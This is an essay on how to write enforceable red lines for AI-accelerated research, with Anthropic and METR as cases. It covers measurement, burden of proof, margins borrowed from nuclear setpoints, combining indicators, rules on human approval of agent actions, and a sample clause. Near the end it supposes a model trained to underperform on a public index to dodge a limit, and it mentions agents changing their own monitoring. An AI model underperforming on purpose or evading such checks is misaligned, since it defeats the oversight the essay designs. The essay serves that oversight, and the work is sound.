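An evaluator who has read a company's records can still disagree with the company about whether it has crossed a red line, as METR did with Anthropic in 2026. More access won't end such disputes if the evidence remains ambiguous. The people who write a red line can end them by specifying in its text what a company must do when nobody is sure whether it has crossed the line.

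### Eight parts of a usable line

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Ability or activity | Companies argue about what the line covers, as with "copy or improve itself" |
| Baseline | "Twice as fast" has no fixed meaning, and a company can pick the comparison that suits it |
| Measurement | One company relies on an index and another on a staff survey, and they get different answers |
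| Number | Each company decides for itself what "substantial" means |
| Adjudicator | The company decides whether it has reached its own limit |
| Deadline | The finding arrives after the company has built its next model |
| Consequence | Everyone agrees that a company has crossed the line, and nothing changes |
| Rule for revision | The company rewrites the line as it gets close, or an obsolete test stays in force |

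Anthropic's February survey shows why developers should specify the measurement in advance. METR objected to the survey's sample size and questions, but only after Anthropic had used the answers. If Anthropic had published the questions, sample size and pass mark beforehand, METR could have objected before anyone knew the result.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a number and a baseline, but it is weaker on the last four parts. A model crosses the threshold for automated research "if we determine" that it has, and Anthropic sets no deadline for deciding. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so the 30 days start only when the company reaches that conclusion. Once a model crosses the line, outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the redactions stop readers from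 judging the report's conclusions, and the company's leaders, its board or its trust decide whether they do.

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve the Risk Reports and propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A notice period would let outsiders object while the old wording still applied.

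Any rule for revising a red line has to allow some changes, because tests go out of date. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines have put model treaty language on their research agenda, including a way to update the technical details without renegotiating the whole agreement. The agenda also covers what governments should do once someone crosses a red line, which few proposals specify.

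### The margin between a warning and a limit

Nuclear engineers also have to act on imperfect readings before conditions become dangerous. A reactor shuts down automatically when an instrument reading reaches a preset value called the trip setpoint. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires a setting at which automatic protection corrects the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit.

Suppose the coolant in a reactor must never get hotter than 350 degrees. It may heat up by another 10 degrees before a shutdown takes effect, so the shutdown must begin by 340, which engineers call the analytical limit. If the sensor can read 6 degrees too low, the reactor has to start shutting down at a reading of 334.

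*Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how to size the allowance for error. Under the industry standard it endorses, engineers must be 95% confident that the allowance covers 95% of the errors. If they have too little data for that, they must choose a value large enough to bound the error and record their reasons.

Instruments also drift between checks. The guide's example is a sensor that may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months and goes 24 months between calibrations. Adding the drift from the four six-month periods gives an allowance of 1%. Combining the four drifts as independent random errors gives only 0.5%, because some of the drift would cancel out. Engineers have to use the larger figure if the errors may all go in the same direction.

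An older NRC analysis describes plants that had set the trip exactly at the limit, with no margin for drift. Others had set it so close to the end of an instrument's range that drift pushed the setpoint off the scale, and the trip could no longer work. A saturated AI test has the same fault, because a model may pass the danger level without its score rising any further.

The same method gives a warning level for a limit of twice the old pace of AI progress. In METR's analysis of Anthropic, the upper end of the interval was about 1.47 times the central estimate. If other estimates are equally uncertain, the true pace could already be twice the old one when the central estimate is only 1.36 times. Suppose the true multiple also rises by 0.1 while the evaluator works and the company winds down its training runs. They then have to start by the time it reaches 1.9, which lowers the warning level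 to a central estimate of about 1.3.

That is a wide margin, and a company whose true factor was 1.3 would set off the warning about half the time. A more precise test would narrow the margin. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing method because the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, and asked for informal estimates of future progress instead. Nuclear engineers with too little data have to assume a large error, which is safer.

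The comparison has limits. Engineers can check a sensor against a known temperature, but nobody has a company with a known acceleration factor to check an index against. Engineers also know from physics roughly where fuel starts to fail, while a factor of 2 is mostly a convenient number. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, so that the margin would protect something more definite.

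### What an eleven-week assessment costs

Bot Mutiny reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic took just over eleven weeks. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would make progress that used to take about 22 weeks, and at five times the old pace, more than a year.

A deadline should therefore get shorter as progress speeds up. If a red line allows for 12 weeks of progress at the old pace between a crossing and a decision, the evaluator has six weeks when progress is twice as fast, and less than two and a half when it is five times as fast. An evaluator could repeat METR's interviews and data analysis that quickly only if it already had people and data access inside the company.

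Regular reporting is slower still. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving it. If a model arrives just after one report, outside comments on it could take about seven months. At double speed, that is 14 months of progress. A company can reduce the effect of this delay by keeping new models out of AI research until the evaluator has finished. Progress would continue with the older models, but a new model could not immediately help build the next one.

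### Who has to prove what

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, whether Anthropic should act on a limit of 2 depends on whether the rule requires proof that the limit has been crossed or proof that it has not.

| Rule | Decision at 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Central estimate that triggers action |
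|---|---|---|
| Act if the central estimate reaches 2 | No | 2 |
| Act if the lower bound reaches 2 | No | About 2.5 |
| Act unless 2 can be ruled out | Yes | About 1.36 |

All three rules use the same evidence and the same limit, but the second requires proof that the company has crossed it, while the third requires proof that it hasn't. METR wrote that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the line, which is enough reason to act under the third rule but not under the other two.

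Anthropic's policy mixes standards of evidence, since AI need only be a "plausible" cause of the doubling but further acceleration must seem "likely". The February 2026 rewrite also reversed the burden of proof. From October 2024 until then, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, whereas it now has to determine that a model is above one.

Requiring a company to stop unless it can rule out a crossing also gives it a reason to gather better evidence. If it had to stop only when someone proved a crossing, it would benefit from weak tests and heavy redactions. But the stricter rule could halt a company because its tests were poor, even if its true factor was well below 2.

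A sensible compromise is to require less evidence for milder measures. A company could give evaluators more data and delay using new models whenever a factor of 2 is possible, and halt training only when the central estimate reaches 2.

Even in a mature industry, people disagree about how much risk of error to accept. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant operators, objected to a draft NRC guide under which a setpoint could leave at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding the analytical limit. If errors are normally distributed, allowing a 5% chance instead would shrink the margin by about a sixth. In the AI example, the same change would raise the warning reading from 1.36 to 1.44.

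### Two indicators instead of one

In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed two open questions about thresholds: how to determine that a company has crossed one, and how to use several together. Combining indicators can reduce false alarms or missed crossings, but with only two indicators, reducing either type of error increases the other.

Suppose two indicators each give a false alarm 10% of the time when the company is below the line and miss 20% of real crossings, and their errors are independent. If the company acts when either one triggers, false alarms rise to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) because either can cause one, but misses fall to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) because both would have to miss the crossing. If it acts only when both trigger, false alarms fall to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), but misses rise to 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

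| Rule | False alarms | Missed crossings |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 10% | 20% |
| Either of two | 19% | 4% |
| Both of two | 1% | 36% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Two of four | 5.2% | 2.7% |

Whether to act on either indicator or wait for both depends on how much harm a missed crossing does compared with a false alarm. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the company has crossed the line. In every 100 such assessments, acting on either indicator would catch about 6.4 more crossings than waiting for both, but it would also cause about 14.4 more false alarms. Acting on either is therefore the better rule if a missed crossing does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm.

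People who expect automated research to end in a loss of control will think the harm from a miss is far greater than that. But a false alarm also makes people less willing to act on the next alarm. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 for about nine months over fears of misuse, and critics of AI safety still cite that decision as an overreaction. Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If errors were independent from one quarter to the next, a company that tested quarterly and acted on either indicator would have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

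Adding more indicators helps prevent both false alarms and missed crossings. The NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings* describes a reactor whose protective system has four instrument channels. Many reactors shut down automatically when two of four channels detect an unsafe condition, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

AI indicators are harder to keep independent. A capability index and a time horizon both rely heavily on programming tasks that a computer can check, so a training method that improves performance on those tasks raises both. If two indicators were always wrong in the same cases, using both would be no better than using one. It would be better for an evaluator to pair an index with a measure that goes wrong for different reasons, such as research projects graded by people.

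### Drawing the line on arrangements

A line can also restrict how a company organises its research, regardless of how capable its models are or how fast they improve. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, announced the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project on self-improving AI with an initial grant of $875,000. The initiative starts from the view that self-improvement will probably build up through better models, better tools and better ways of connecting agents, rather than arrive in a single breakthrough. There is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

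If that is right, tests of a single model can miss the danger, because the same model can be an engineer's assistant in one company and part of an unattended research loop in another. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the project's series, Jackson asks where ordinary AI development ends and self-improvement begins, and which configurations need more protection. A configuration here includes the agents' tools and permissions, and the points at which a person must approve their work.

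A red line might forbid AI agents to start a large training run, or to put a new model to work on AI research, without human approval. Inspectors could check compliance from permissions and logs, without a baseline or an estimate of how much of a company's progress was due to AI. The company could also comply from the first day, before anyone had measured an acceleration.

Anthropic already has a mild rule that depends on how a model is used. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", regardless of the model's test scores. The rule requires a report but doesn't limit the research.

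The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, suggests that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, although AI systems write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. A red line could require that people keep making those decisions. This would not slow the work much at first, since it would mainly forbid companies to hand over to AI systems decisions that people still make.

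A red line that requires human approval of AI-run experiments would be hard to word. Scribner (2026) reported in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. If one instruction from a researcher leads to 500 training runs, it is unclear whether she has approved all of them or only the first. A rule that requires approval for each run is clear, but she could satisfy it by clicking "approve" 500 times. Doing that in a 40-hour week would leave her less than five minutes for each run.

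Evaluators could test whether approval depends on a proposal's quality by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray display.

The more serious weakness of a red line on arrangements is that a company can change its arrangements quickly. It could comply for a year while its models became able to do all of its research, then remove the approval step in an afternoon. A capability threshold would have given some warning. A line on arrangements also doesn't stop a thief from taking the model and running it without any approvals, and a company could progress at three times its old pace while people still approve every step. This kind of line works best alongside a measure of speed or ability.

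### A sample clause

The clause below combines these parts. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real agreement would need definitions for several of its terms.

1. The clause applies to any company that uses AI agents to develop frontier models.
2. The baseline is the company's average rate of progress from January 2023 to December 2024.
3. Every three months, an evaluator tests the company's models on a named capability index and on a secret set of research tasks that people grade. The tests include unreleased models and models from the baseline period. Each test gives an acceleration factor with a 95% interval.
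4. The company reaches the warning level when the upper end of either interval is 2 or more, and the limit when both central estimates are 2 or more. It also reaches the warning level if agents start a training run of more than 10^24 operations, put a new model to work on AI research or change their own monitoring without a person's approval. Approvals don't count if reviewers miss more than a tenth of the flawed proposals that the evaluator plants.
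5. A government body appoints and pays the evaluator. The evaluator's finding binds the company during any appeal.
6. The evaluator decides within four weeks of the start of each test. A company that withholds or falsifies data has reached the limit.
7. At the warning level, the company keeps any newly trained model out of AI research until the next finding. At the limit, it stops training more capable models within two days. It may restart when the evaluator confirms that people can review and reverse the agents' work to a published standard, or that something other than AI caused the acceleration.
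8. The government body may replace a saturated test after running the old and new tests on the same models and giving 90 days' notice. It may not change a test or a number while the evaluator is deciding or the company is at the limit.

The first case is a clear crossing, where the index gives a factor of 3 and the research tasks give 2.6. Both central estimates are above 2, so the company must stop. If it crossed the line just after the previous test, up to 13 weeks would pass before the next test and another four before the decision. At three times its old pace, the company could make almost as much progress in those 17 weeks as it used to make in a year. Monthly tests would roughly halve that amount. The warning level should also have slowed the company earlier, unless its progress sped up very suddenly.

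In a borderline case, the index gives METR's figures for Anthropic, 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the research tasks give 1.6 with an interval of 1.3 to 2.4. This puts the company at the warning level but below the limit, so it can keep training models but can't use the new ones for AI research. The company and the evaluator may still disagree about the true factor, but they both know what the company has to do. The warning could last a long time, because with intervals this wide both estimates must fall below about 1.36 to end it. The company can also end it by helping to build better tests. If the margins on the research tasks were half as wide on a ratio scale, an estimate of 1.6 would have an upper end of 1.96, and that test would no longer trigger the warning.

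Suppose the company trains its latest model to do badly on the public index in order to avoid the limit. The index gives 1.3, with an upper end of 1.9, while the secret tasks give 2.4. The company is still at the warning level, because either test is enough for that, but it avoids the limit, which requires both. The evaluator would have to prove that the company falsified its results, and the gap between the two tests is a reason to investigate but not proof. Allowing either test to trigger the limit would remove this loophole but cause many more false halts. Adding a third test and requiring two of the three to trigger the limit would be a better fix.

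The approval rule is harder to cheat. If the company has one manager approve 240 steps in an eight-hour day, the manager has two minutes for each and will probably miss many of the planted flaws. The company could learn to recognise the planted proposals, so the evaluator would have to base them on real ones.

A one-time jump could cause a false alarm. If one much bigger model adds a normal year's gain on top of the usual one, the factor for that year is 2, although the company's underlying pace hasn't changed. The same model would probably cause the same jump on the research tasks, so requiring both tests gives little protection, and the company would have to stop.

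A company that has stopped training produces no new models from which to measure its pace, so waiting for the next test wouldn't help. The clause therefore lets it restart by showing that something other than AI caused the acceleration. The company would have to supply its compute, staffing and training records, and meanwhile it could lose weeks of work and fall somewhat behind its rivals. Attribution is as difficult here as in Anthropic's policy, but the uncertainty now counts against the company that holds the records. A company that had kept good records from the start could restart sooner.
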